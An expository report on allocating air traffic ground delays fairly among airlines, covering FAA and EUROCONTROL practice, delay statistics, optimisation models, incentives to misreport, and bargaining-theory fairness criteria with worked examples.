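# Fair allocation of ground delays among self-interested flights competing for congested airspace

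## Congested airspace, ground delay and the parties involved

Air traffic flow management keeps the number of aircraft in each part of the sky, and on the approach to each airport, within what controllers and runways can handle. When more flights plan to use a stretch of airspace or a runway than it can take, some must arrive there later, usually by waiting on the ground at their departure airport. This wait is called ground delay. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which flights wait and for how long. In most of Europe, the Network Manager at EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, decides. This report uses "authority" for both.

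The flights belong to competing airlines, which know things about their own flights that the authority does not. Every airline has reason to say that it would lose a great deal from a late arrival, even if it would lose very little. A rule for allocating delay therefore has to address both who should wait and whether airlines will report truthfully when their reports affect the outcome. Authorities and researchers have used or proposed many such rules, from timetable order to auctions, artificial currencies and votes.

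### Sectors and capacity

A sector is a block of airspace that one team of controllers handles at a time. A team can keep only so many aircraft safely apart, so each sector has a declared capacity, which flow managers usually express as entries per hour. Airports have a similar limit, which depends on their runways and the surrounding airspace. EUROCONTROL's *Monthly Briefing July 2025* (2025) defines air traffic flow management (ATFM) delay as the delay that arises when the flights planned through a sector or into an airport exceed its declared capacity and the Network Manager issues departure slots that keep some of them on the ground.

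Capacity changes from day to day. Thunderstorms close routes, and poor visibility forces wider gaps between landing aircraft. A control centre that is short of staff cannot open all its sectors. In Europe, shortages of capacity and staff accounted for 58% of en-route ATFM delay in 2025, compared with 28% for weather, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026).

Weather causes most delay minutes in the United States. *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), published by the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), attributes 75% of delay minutes between 2015 and 2025 to weather. The FAA's *FAQ* on weather gives 74% for the six years to May 2023. Staffing also causes delays. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, when controllers went unpaid for weeks, staffing caused 34% of the delay minutes that were not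 due to weather. Even before the shutdown, on the evening of 30 August 2025, staffing was the stated reason for the only national program on the FAA's *National Airspace System Status* page.

### Why flights wait on the ground

Before 1981, the FAA let flights take off even when their destination was full. Schummer and Vohra (2013), in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, write that these aircraft circled in holding patterns until they could land, or diverted to another airport when they ran low on fuel. An aircraft waiting at the gate burns almost no fuel, and controllers don't have to keep it apart from other aircraft. IATA notes that airlines in Europe take practically all delay of this kind at the gate, whereas about 18% of US delays build up en route and add considerably to fuel costs.

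Ground delay also has a drawback. The authority must impose it hours ahead, based on a forecast, and if the fog lifts early, flights that could have landed are still waiting at distant airports. Some flights are also still held in the air. The FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* lists 30,021 airborne holdings in fiscal year 2024, down from a yearly average of 37,105 in 2017–2019.

### Programs, regulations and shared decisions

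The US uses a ground delay program when an airport's capacity is reduced. The FAA's command center in Virginia sets a time window, an arrival rate and a scope, which is the set of flights the program covers. Software then creates slots at that rate, each a time when one flight may land. In Schummer and Vohra's example, an airport that normally lands 60 flights an hour can land only 30 under a program, so thirty two-minute slots replace sixty one-minute slots. According to *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide from the US business-aviation association NBAA, the original software assigned these slots and added delay in sequence until demand equalled capacity.

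Flights take the slots in the order of the original timetable, a rule known as ration-by-schedule. When cancellations later leave gaps, a procedure called compression moves other flights into earlier slots. A flight's take-off time depends on its arrival slot and estimated flying time, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. For example, a flight with a slot at 15:40 and an estimated flying time of two hours and ten minutes must take off at 13:30.

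An airspace flow program does the same for a constrained region of airspace. The FAA describes it as an imaginary line in space, usually beside a band of storms. Any flight whose planned route crosses the line gets a departure time that brings it there when there is room. In fiscal year 2024, the FAA ran 765 ground delay programs at the 30 core airports and 186 airspace flow programs. Of the airspace flow programs, 145 involved two control centers, Jacksonville and Miami.

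Europe uses one instrument, the regulation, for both sectors and airports. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (Hoang and Delahaye, 2025) describes how it works. Local flow managers compare expected traffic with capacity and propose a regulation to the Network Manager when they foresee an overload. Once the Network Manager agrees, the regulation takes effect with a location, a set of traffic flows, a time window and an entry rate. The Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA) program then builds a list of slots at that rate and gives each affected flight a calculated take-off time on a first planned, first served basis.

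Each control centre makes its own proposals, so regulations along the same stream of traffic can work against one another. Recomputing everything whenever the situation changes would not easily fix this, because every new take-off time requires another round of messages and disrupts airlines' plans for crews and aircraft. Hoang and Delahaye report that the standing advice to controllers is to avoid unnecessary changes. This limits any allocation rule in practice.

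Airlines also take part in allocating slots. Under collaborative decision making, a framework the FAA and the airlines developed together, airlines share current data on their delays and cancellations and keep control over how they use the slots they receive. An airline may swap slots among its own flights, and if it cancels one flight, it may move another into the vacated slot. Schummer and Vohra interpret this as a form of property right, in which the slot belongs to the airline rather than to the flight using it.

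### How much delay there is

EUROCONTROL counted 11.1 million flights in Europe in 2025, with an average ATFM delay of 2.4 minutes per flight, or roughly 27 million minutes in total. En-route delay accounted for 1.7 of the 2.4 minutes, a fifth less than in 2024 but still almost twice the EU target of 0.9. EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that delay in the first six weeks of summer 2026 was 23% lower than a year earlier, although traffic was 2% higher. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026) gives a total of 3.1 million minutes for June.

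ATFM delay falls on a minority of flights, so very few wait the average two or three minutes. In the second week of July 2026 the average was 2.66 minutes per flight, but only 18% of flights were delayed, by nearly 15 minutes each on average. EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026) gives an average of 3.37 minutes for the week before, when 21% of flights were delayed. That works out at about 16 minutes per delayed flight, and some will have waited far longer.

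IATA counts 22.9 million minutes of delay in the US system in 2025, up from 14.4 million in 2015, while scheduled passenger flights grew by only 4.9%. IATA is the airlines' lobby and has an interest in the FAA's record looking poor, but the figures come from the FAA's own database. The US total cannot be compared with the European one because it includes time lost on taxiways and in the air and leaves out delays shorter than 15 minutes. Europe records delays from one minute upwards, and 65% of the European flights with air traffic control delay between 2015 and 2025 waited less than 15 minutes.

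Manual entry and inconsistent reporting of causes have also made the US records less reliable, according to an FAA audit that ended in June 2026 and is described in AIN's *FAA’s Wilbur System To Improve Flight Delay Data Efficiencies* (2026). This probably affects the split between weather, staffing and other causes more than the upward trend.

### Flights wait, airlines decide

Schummer and Vohra treat airlines, rather than individual flights, as the agents. An airline with several flights in the same program cares about their combined outcome and may be willing to hold one back for the sake of another. It might also misstate the earliest time one flight can arrive in order to get a better slot for a different one. An airline's size therefore matters. The Ryanair Group, which operated 3,184 flights a day in Europe in 2025, will often have several in one regulation, whereas an operator with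 a single flight has nothing to swap it with.

Airlines know things about their flights that the authority does not. An airline is the first to learn that an aircraft has a mechanical fault or that a crew is stuck elsewhere, so it is the first to know when a flight could use a slot. It also knows which flights it plans to cancel. Under the procedure that the FAA used before ration-by-schedule, an airline that reported a mechanical delay was likely to be given a further delay by the program, so, by the FAA's own account, airlines did not send in the information. In a 1996 memo that Schummer and Vohra quote, the US Department of Transportation asked whether there was any way to detect an airline holding a slot that it did not plan to use.

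Outsiders eventually find out about feasible times and cancellations because they can see whether the flight turns up, but the cost of a delay is much harder for them to check. This cost includes rebooking, meals and hotels for passengers who miss connections, as well as compensation, crew time and some maintenance. IATA estimates that US delays from traffic volume, equipment failures and other causes such as staffing, excluding weather and runway problems, cost $10.9 billion over the decade to 2025, and that airlines bore 84% of this.

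This cost rises unevenly with the length of the delay. The first ten minutes may cost an airline almost nothing if the timetable has some slack. Another ten may cause thirty passengers to miss their connections. If the delay continues, the crew may reach its limit on duty hours, and the airline must then find a relief crew for the rest of the day's flights. Meanwhile, the aircraft gets later for its next departure. Knock-on delay from earlier flights is the largest single cause of late departures in Europe, accounting for 6.5 of the average 14.6 minutes of delay per flight (Euronews, 2026).

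IATA finds that a minute within a long delay generally costs more than a minute within a short one. In Europe, about two-thirds of delayed flights are delayed by 15 minutes or less, but they account for only 18% of the cost of delay. Part of that gap arises simply because short delays contain few minutes. Still, an authority that counts only minutes will treat two delays as equal even when one costs many times more than the other.

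### Some terms from mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. A mechanism is a rule that turns their reports into an outcome. For ground delay, participants may report feasible times, cancellations or costs, and the outcome is an assignment of flights to slots, sometimes with payments.

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other feasible assignment would make one airline better off without making another worse off. An assignment can be Pareto efficient even if it gives most of the delay to one airline.

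A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It can be strategy-proof for one kind of report but not another. For example, a rule may give airlines no reason to lie about feasible times and still reward them for hiding a cancellation. A mechanism is individually rational if it leaves no participant worse off than under a stated baseline. The choice of baseline matters because an airline that does no worse than under timetable order might still do worse than under another baseline.

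### Six flights and one sector

Suppose that three airlines, A, B and C, have six flights due at the same sector within 25 minutes.

| Flight | Airline | Due at the sector | Cost of one minute of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 9:00 | €20 |
| B1 | B | 9:05 | €20 |
| A2 | A | 9:10 | €20 |
| C1 | C | 9:15 | €100 |
| B2 | B | 9:20 | €20 |
| A3 | A | 9:25 | €20 |

Capacity falls to one flight every ten minutes, leaving six slots, the first at 9:00 and the last at 9:50. No flight can enter the sector before its due time. The cost per minute of delay stays the same however long the delay lasts, a simplification that keeps the sums easy. The authority can get the due times from the timetable, but it can learn the costs only from the airlines.

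## Minimising average delay, and who then waits

The most obvious aim for an authority is to minimise total delay, which also minimises average delay when the number of flights is fixed. Under this average-delay objective, every minute counts the same, whichever flight waits, and the authority can work out the schedule from the timetable and the capacities alone. Bertsimas, Lulli and Odoni (2011), in *An Integer Optimization Approach to Large-Scale Air Traffic Flow Management*, trace the first mathematical formulation to a 1987 paper by Odoni. Most models since have minimised some combination of ground and airborne delay.

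### One sector: the total is always the same

In the six-flight example, the slots fall 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes after 9:00, which adds up to 150. The due times fall 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes after 9:00, which adds up to 75. A flight's delay is its slot time minus its due time, so:

total delay = sum of slot times − sum of due times = 150 − 75 = 75 minutes

The average is 12.5 minutes. Neither sum depends on which flight takes which slot, so the order makes no difference to the total.

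The objective does rule out waste. If the authority left the 9:10 slot empty and added one at 10:00, the total would rise to 125 minutes. But there are 36 ways to fill all six slots without sending a flight in before its due time, and all 36 tie. Here are the delays, in minutes, under three of them:

| Flight | Timetable order | C1 as early as possible | B1 last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
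| B1 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| A2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C1 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| B2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A3 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Total delay | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Total cost | €2,700 | €1,900 | €2,700 |

Airline A waits 45 minutes in the second schedule and 15 in the third. B1 waits either five minutes or 45, depending on the schedule. An authority that considers only average delay has no reason to prefer one of these schedules over another.

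Ruiz, Kadour and Choroba (2019) write in *A novel air traffic flow management model to optimise network delay* that flow managers accept timetable order partly because they assume it minimises the total delay in a regulation. In a single sector it does, but so does every other order that uses all the slots, so the case for timetable order there has to rest on something other than efficiency.

### Minutes, money and knock-on delay

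Cost does depend on the order. Each minute of delay costs €20 for every flight except C1, for which it costs €100. With the total delay fixed at 75 minutes, the total cost is €1,500 plus €80 for each minute that C1 waits. It ranges from €1,900, when C1 takes the 9:20 slot, to €4,300, when C1 goes last. Minimising delay therefore doesn't necessarily minimise cost, which may fall anywhere in that range.

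To minimise cost, though, the authority must ask the airlines what their delays cost, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it schedules flights by reported cost and settles ties by timetable order. Honest reports produce the middle schedule in the table, where B2 waits 20 minutes. If airline B claims that delaying B2 costs €200 a minute, B2 gets the 9:20 slot and does not wait, which saves B €400. C1 moves to 9:30, which costs airline C €1,000, and A2 moves to 9:40, which costs airline A €200. The true total rises from €1,900 to €2,700, the same as under timetable order. Airlines cannot gain by exaggerating their costs under the average-delay objective, because it does not use them.

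An authority could instead count the delay that a late arrival causes later in the day, which it can partly estimate from timetables. Montlaur and Delgado (2020) do this for arrivals at Paris Charles de Gaulle in *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*. They subtract the minimum time each aircraft needs on the ground from its next scheduled departure time, which gives the latest it can arrive without delaying its next flight. They count each minute past that point as a further 1.8 minutes, because in 2014 each minute of original delay in Europe caused 0.8 minutes of knock-on delay on average.

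With this measure, the total now depends on the order of the flights. Suppose two flights are due at 9:00 and one has to wait until 9:20. If the aircraft that waits has half an hour to spare before its next departure, the count is 20 minutes. If it has no time to spare, the count is 20 + 1.8 × 20 = 56 minutes. The authority should therefore hold the aircraft with time to spare, but an airline that builds generous slack into its timetable will then wait more often than one that builds in none.

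Montlaur and Delgado also minimise total passenger delay, which includes the hours people wait at the hub for another flight after missing a connection. In their earlier work, the schedule that minimised this delay was best for passengers but caused more knock-on delay for aircraft than a schedule designed around flights. Some of the schedules in the Paris study helped one group without harming the other. But authorities don't usually have data on individual connections, so in practice they count flights.

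### Two sectors: the through-flight always waits

Once flights cross more than one congested sector, the order starts to affect the total even when the authority counts only minutes. The smallest example needs three flights and two sectors, each of which can take one flight per period:

- T, a through-flight, needs sector 1 in period 1 and sector 2 in period 2.
- L1, a local flight, needs sector 1 in period 1.
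- L2, another local flight, needs sector 2 in period 2.

If T waits on the ground for one period, it enters sector 1 in period 2 and sector 2 in period 3. Both local flights go on time, and the total delay is one period. If T goes on time, L1 and L2 each wait one period, and the total is two. Holding T for one period is the only way to minimise total delay.

If airlines fly the same timetable every day, minimising average delay will make T wait every day and never delay the local flights. The imbalance grows with the number of full sectors T crosses. If T crosses *k* of them, each with one local flight that wants the same period as T, holding T causes one period of delay and letting it through causes *k*. With ten such sectors, letting T leave on time even once would delay ten local flights by one period each, adding nine periods to the total delay.

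There is a reasonable argument for holding T, since its on-time departure uses two scarce places and each local flight uses only one. If one airline operated all three flights, it would probably hold T itself. But T may belong to an airline that gets nothing in return. Theories of fair division address what share of the delay T ought to bear, but the average-delay objective does not.

T's airline may be able to file a route that avoids sector 1 and still reaches sector 2 in period 2. T would then compete only with L2, and holding either flight would add one period of delay, so T would have at least a chance of leaving on time. The airline may find this worthwhile even if the detour burns more fuel. Airlines can therefore gain by planning their flights around the rule, even though they cannot gain here by lying about costs.

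### How the optimisation works

With thousands of flights, nobody can compare the schedules by hand. The standard method, which Bertsimas and Stock Patterson published in 1998, is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown is 0 or 1. Bertsimas and colleagues use the same variables in their later model.

The variable *w*(*f*, *j*, *t*) equals 1 if flight *f* has reached sector or airport *j* by period *t*, and 0 if it has not. The word "by" matters, because once the variable becomes 1 it stays at 1. When T waits for one period, its variables look like this:

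| Has T reached it yet? | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sector 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Destination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the other quantities the program uses are differences between neighbouring entries. Along a row, *w*(*f*, *j*, *t*) − *w*(*f*, *j*, *t* − 1) equals 1 only in the period when the flight arrives at *j*. Down a column, the entry for sector 1 minus the entry for sector 2 equals 1 only while T is inside sector 1.

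Airport capacity limits the first kind of difference. For each airport *k* and period *t*, the number of take-offs must not exceed the departure capacity:

sum over flights leaving *k* of [*w*(*f*, *k*, *t*) − *w*(*f*, *k*, *t* − 1)] ≤ departure capacity of *k* at *t*

A matching constraint covers landings. Sector capacity limits the second kind of difference, where *j′* is the next sector on the flight's route:

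sum over flights crossing *j* of [*w*(*f*, *j*, *t*) − *w*(*f*, *j′*, *t*)] ≤ capacity of *j* at *t*

This counts the aircraft inside the sector at one time rather than entries per hour.

Connection constraints keep each flight's movements physically possible. If a flight needs at least *m* periods to cross sector *j*, it cannot have reached the next sector by period *t* + *m* unless it had reached *j* by period *t*:

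*w*(*f*, *j′*, *t* + *m*) ≤ *w*(*f*, *j*, *t*)

A similar constraint prevents an aircraft's second flight from leaving until its first has landed and the turnaround time has passed. Another prevents any variable from changing from 1 back to 0.

The objective is a weighted sum of the flights' ground and air delays. A flight's total delay is its landing period minus its scheduled landing period. Its ground delay is its take-off period minus its scheduled take-off period, and the rest is air delay, which usually has a higher weight. In the three-flight example, the program gives T the values in the table above and does not delay L1 or L2, so the total delay is one period.

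Bertsimas and Stock Patterson showed that several of these constraints exactly describe edges of the set of whole-number solutions. A solver can therefore start with the much easier problem that allows fractions and get close to a usable schedule. The 2011 model adds rerouting and speed control, and it runs fast enough for practical use on a network the size of the whole US system. With rerouting, the authority can send T around a full sector instead of holding it at the gate, although T still bears the cost of the longer flight.

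The constraints cover aircraft, airports and sectors, but none refers to an airline or to the previous day. The program therefore cannot take into account that T also waited yesterday.

### Making long delays cost more

Bertsimas and colleagues want to assign delay "fairly" while keeping the total low, so they raise each flight's delay to a power slightly above 1, written 1 + ε, before adding up. Suppose two flights have to absorb two periods of delay between them. The plain total is the same whether one flight waits for both periods or each waits for one. With ε = 0.1, one flight waiting for two periods counts as 2^1.1, or about 2.14, while two flights waiting for one period each count as 1 + 1 = 2, so the program splits the delay.

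The formula uses a larger ε for delay in the air than for delay on the ground, so it penalises waiting at the gate less. It also applies the power to a flight's total delay, then subtracts a discount for the part spent on the ground. If it penalised the two parts separately, a flight with one period of each would count as 1 + 1 = 2, the same as two flights with one period each, and the tie would return. But because 1 to any power is 1, a single period of delay counts the same in the air as on the ground, so the formula favours waiting at the gate only from the second period.

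In a single sector, the exponent breaks all ties in favour of timetable order. Whenever a later flight goes ahead of an earlier one, swapping them leaves the total delay unchanged and makes their delays more equal, which lowers the objective. The 36 schedules in the six-flight example therefore reduce to one. The exponent applies to minutes rather than euros, so this schedule is not the cheapest, and C1 still waits 15 minutes at €100 a minute.

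The exponent does not help T, because a higher power penalises long delays more heavily and T's delay is no longer than either local flight's would be. Holding T for one period counts as 1, and holding both local flights for one period each counts as 2, whatever the value of ε.

T can still go last in a longer queue, even though its own wait becomes long. Suppose that each of the two sectors has three local flights, due in consecutive periods starting from the one that T wants, and that both sectors are free after that. If T goes last, it waits three periods. If T goes first, all six local flights are delayed by one period. With ε = 0.1, T's wait counts as 3^1.1, or about 3.35, while the local flights' delays count as 6 in total. If T goes after one or two periods, the total delay also counts as more than 3.35, so T goes last.

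A much steeper penalty changes the schedule. With ε = 1, which squares each delay, T's three-period delay counts as 9. The best schedule instead holds T and four local flights for one period each, which counts as 5. The total delay rises from three periods to five, and T still does not leave on time. A small ε therefore works well as a tie-breaker, but an authority that wants to protect through-flights with the exponent alone has to accept much more total delay.

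### Tests on US and European traffic

Bertsimas and Gupta (2016), in *Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested delay minimisation on six days of US traffic. Their schedules had about 23% less delay than actually occurred. Even half that reduction would be large, but the figure probably overstates the benefit because a program of this kind works from known capacities, whereas the FAA had to act on forecasts.

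The same schedules contained roughly 500 to 900 reversals a day, in which one flight arrives ahead of another that the timetable had placed before it. The saving must require some of these reversals, as when T gives way to flights due later. Others may be accidental, because many schedules tie on the objective and a solver can return any of them. Bertsimas and Gupta go on to add limits on reversals to the program, which can remove the accidental ones without adding any delay.

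Europe has more trouble of this kind because much of its congestion is en route. Lulli and Odoni (2007), in *The European air traffic flow management problem*, modelled a network of airports and sectors with limited capacity and found that efficiency and equity can conflict fundamentally. They thought this might have serious consequences for collaborative decision making in Europe. An airline whose flights regularly wait for the good of the network has little reason to cooperate with the plan.

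They also found that it is sometimes better to hold a flight in the air than on the ground, even though this is more expensive. Consider a flight that is due to cross sector 1 in period 1, uncongested airspace in period 2 and sector 2 in period 3. Sector 2 has no room until period 4. Sector 1 can take one flight per period, and three local flights are due there in periods 2, 3 and 4. If the flight waits at the gate for one period, it takes the first local flight's place and pushes all three back, for a total delay of four periods. If it leaves on time and circles in the uncongested airspace, the total delay is one period. Holding it in the air is better unless a period in the air costs more than four on the ground.

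In Europe, the CASA program allocates places in planned order and does not minimise total delay. A flight that crosses several regulations takes the longest delay that any of them would impose, and CASA then forces a place for it in the others at the times it will now reach them. Ruiz and colleagues show that this can help or harm other flights. If the delayed flight gives up a place near the front of a second queue, the flights behind it move up. If CASA places it just ahead of a flight that was already waiting, that flight moves back and may push others back too.

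The alternative from Ruiz and colleagues keeps CASA's order and makes small changes to the slots of selected flights. In simulations of traffic from summer 2018, it cut total delay by 27% on average and the proportion of flights delayed by more than 15 minutes by 42%. So a large part of the saving may be available without a full optimisation. A full optimisation would also struggle to produce a new answer in under a minute, as European operations ideally require. Ruiz and colleagues assumed that small changes to a fair order would leave it fair enough, and left later trials to check this. The assumption could fail if the same few flights waited longer every day, which a 27% average saving doesn't rule out.

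Evening out the burden between airlines may raise the total cost fairly little. In *Central authority controlled ATFM*, a later network model in which one body makes all the decisions, balancing the cost per flight among airlines raised the network's total cost by 0.2% to 3.0%. But balance between airlines is a weaker requirement than balance between flights. An airline with one flight like T and several local ones can have about the same average cost per flight as other airlines even if the passengers on T are late every day.

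## Fairness criteria from bargaining and social choice

If flight T meets the same two local flights at the same two sectors every day, the authority can hold T on some days and the local flights on others. Two branches of economics offer ways to divide the days. Social choice theory combines the parties' gains into a single number and picks the outcome that maximizes it. Bargaining theory starts from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, known as axioms, and identifies the agreements that meet them.

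Both describe an outcome by its utilities, which are numbers that measure how well each party does. Here the parties are the three flights, and a flight's utility is the share of days on which it is on time. Let *p* be the share of days on which T waits. T's utility is then 1 − *p*. Each local flight is on time exactly when T waits, so its utility is *p*. The total delay is one period on days when T waits and two on the others:

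expected total delay = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − *p*

### Four ways to divide the days

The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the utilities, which is equivalent to the average-delay objective. Here the sum is (1 − *p*) + *p* + *p* = 1 + *p*, which is largest when T always waits.

The max-min solution makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. The smaller of 1 − *p* and *p* is largest when both are 1/2, so T waits every other day. If several outcomes tie, a fuller version of the criterion compares them by how well off the second worst-off party is, then the third. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, trace the criterion to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is acceptable only to the extent that it improves the position of the worst-off.

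The Nash solution maximises the product of the utilities, here (1 − *p*) × *p* × *p*, which peaks at *p* = 2/3. Letting each of the three flights decide who waits on one day in three would give the same result, because both local flights would make T wait and T would make them wait. The solution is also called proportional fairness, because under any other outcome the percentage gains would add up to no more than the percentage losses. If T waited on half the days instead of two-thirds, its own utility would rise by 50% and that of each local flight would fall by 25%, so the total gain would equal the total loss.

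The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could get if the others' interests were ignored, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Any of the three flights could be on time every day if the others always gave way, so each is on time on half the days, as under max-min.

| Solution | Days on which T waits | T on time | Each local flight on time | Expected total delay |
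|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | all | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Max-min, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Max-min and Kalai–Smorodinsky differ when some parties have less to gain than others. Suppose T's aircraft comes in late from an earlier flight so often that T could be on time on at most 60% of days. Max-min still gives every flight half the days. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each flight the same share of its own maximum, 62.5%, so T is on time on 37.5% of days and the local flights on 62.5%. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, note that Kalai–Smorodinsky tends to favour parties with greater opportunities.

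### The axioms behind the two bargaining solutions

John Nash showed in 1950 that only one solution to a two-party bargaining problem satisfies four axioms. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, set them out:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Invariance to units: the agreement does not change if one party measures its gains in euros instead of minutes.
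- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three in 1975 and replaced the fourth with monotonicity. Roughly, if new outcomes improve one party's prospects without changing the other's maximum, the first party must not end up worse off. For two parties, *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes a straight line from the outcome without an agreement to the point where both parties get their maximum. The solution lies where this line leaves the set of feasible outcomes.

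Under the Nash solution, extra capacity can leave an airline worse off. Suppose one plan saves airlines A and B 75 minutes each, a second saves A 100 minutes and B nothing, a third does the reverse, and the authority can alternate between plans. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick 75 minutes each. Extra capacity then allows a new plan that saves A 100 minutes and B 70. The Nash solution moves to this plan because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. B now saves five minutes less than before, even though the most it could save, for any given saving to A, is at least as large as it was. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both savings to about 77 minutes. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, treats this as a possible weakness of Nash bargaining.

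The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the opposite problem, since an airline can lose out when plans that nobody was going to use are ruled out. Suppose that A can save up to 200 minutes and B up to 100, and that each minute saved for B reduces A's saving by two. Both solutions give A 100 minutes and B 50. If a new restriction rules out all plans that save A more than 100 minutes, the Nash solution stays the same because the agreed plan is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about 67 minutes each, so A loses a third of its saving. Airlines therefore have a reason to make extreme plans look feasible. Because capacity changes from hour to hour, an authority using the Nash solution could have to explain to an airline that it lost out because the weather improved, which would be awkward. But an authority that has to rely on airlines to report their own best cases may still find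 the Nash solution safer.

With more than two parties, Kalai–Smorodinsky can also waste slots. Suppose a second local flight joins L2 in sector 2, so that three flights want the same slot there, while only T and L1 compete in sector 1. Equal fractions would put each flight on time on a third of days. On another third, L1 would be delayed even though sector 1 was empty in the contested period. Cao and colleagues credit Alvin Roth with proving that this can happen, and Haruo Imai with a fix that raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Under this fix, L1 would be on time on two-thirds of days.

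### One formula with a dial

Alpha-fairness joins three of these solutions in one family. The authority picks a number α of zero or more and maximises

*W* = sum over parties of *u*^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or the sum of log *u* if α = 1

where *u* is a party's utility. A small extra gain for a party adds *u*^(−α) per unit to this total, so it counts for more when the party has little. If one party has half the utility of another, a unit for the first counts as much as one unit for the second when α = 0, two when α = 1 and four when α = 2. The formula gives the utilitarian solution at α = 0 and the Nash solution at α = 1, and it approaches max-min as α grows without limit.

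Now let T cross *k* full sectors, each with one local flight. The best *p* is where a slightly larger share of on-time days is worth as much to T as to the *k* local flights together:

(1 − *p*)^(−α) = *k* × *p*^(−α), which gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *k*^(1/α)

| α | *p* for *k* = 2 | Expected total delay | *p* for *k* = 10 | Expected total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
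| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| ∞ (max-min) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 |

With two sectors, the choice of α has little effect on total delay, but with ten, max-min causes about three times as much delay as the Nash solution. The expected total under Nash is 2*k*/(*k* + 1) periods, which stays below two however many sectors T crosses. Under max-min it is (*k* + 1)/2, which keeps growing with *k*. Using max-min to protect flights on long routes through busy airspace would therefore add a lot of delay. The Nash solution lets T through on only one day in *k* + 1, but it adds less than one period a day to the network's total delay.

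The formula does not determine which α an authority should use. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* calls the parameter hard to interpret in practice, and *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) describes the usual workaround of solving the problem for several values and then checking whether any result looks acceptable.

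### Why a single day cannot be shared

All of this depends on having many days. On any one day, either T is on time and both local flights are late, or the reverse. The utilities are (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1), so the minimum and the product are 0 in both cases, and neither max-min nor Nash can separate the two schedules. If the authority breaks the tie by looking at the second worst-off flight, it holds T, as it would if it minimised total delay. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) notes that when a problem has only separate, indivisible outcomes, a proportionally fair one may not exist, although max-min and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always exist in the problems it covers.

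Rotation makes any mixture of the two extreme outcomes feasible, so the set of feasible utilities becomes convex. A lottery does the same for expected utilities, and it works even for flights that will never meet again. But the flight that loses the lottery still bears the full delay. If the authority drew lots every morning with a two-thirds chance of holding T, T would be held on all five days in about one working week in eight. A fixed rota avoids such runs, but it needs the same flights to meet in the same sectors often enough for each to get a turn, and congestion caused by storms and staff shortages may not recur that regularly.

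### What fairness can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, define two measures of the loss from choosing one value of α over another. The price of fairness is the fraction by which total utility under a fair solution falls short of the largest possible total. The price of efficiency is the fraction by which the worst-off party's utility falls short of the best possible minimum when the authority chooses a solution other than max-min.

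In the three-flight example, the total utility is 2 under the utilitarian solution, where T always waits, 5/3 under Nash and 3/2 under max-min. The price of fairness is therefore 17% for Nash and 25% for max-min. T is on time on half the days under max-min, a third under Nash and none under the utilitarian solution, so the price of efficiency is 33% for Nash and 100% for the utilitarian solution.

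Bertsimas and colleagues prove limits on both prices that hold for any problem with *n* parties, provided that the set of feasible utilities is convex, closed and bounded, and that every party has the same maximum utility:

price of fairness ≤ 1 − min over *x* from 1 to *n* of [*x*^(1 + 1/α) + *n* − *x*] / [*x*^(1 + 1/α) + (*n* − *x*)*x*]

price of efficiency ≤ 1 − min over *x* from λ to 1 of [(*n* − 1)*x* + *x*^(1 − α)] / [*n* − 1 + *x*^(1 − α)]

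Here λ is the number between 0 and 1 at which *n* − 1 + λ^(−α)(λ − 1) = 0. For the Nash solution, the first limit has its minimum at *x* = √*n* and simplifies to 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*. This limit is 25% for four parties and 81% for a hundred, so the guarantee is useful for a few large airlines but nearly useless if the parties are individual flights.

The three-flight example reaches the limit for max-min, which is exactly 25% for three parties, and comes just below the limit of 18% for Nash, because it resembles the bad cases that Bertsimas and colleagues construct. Those cases are communication networks in which some data flows use one link each and others use every link. The long flows correspond to T.

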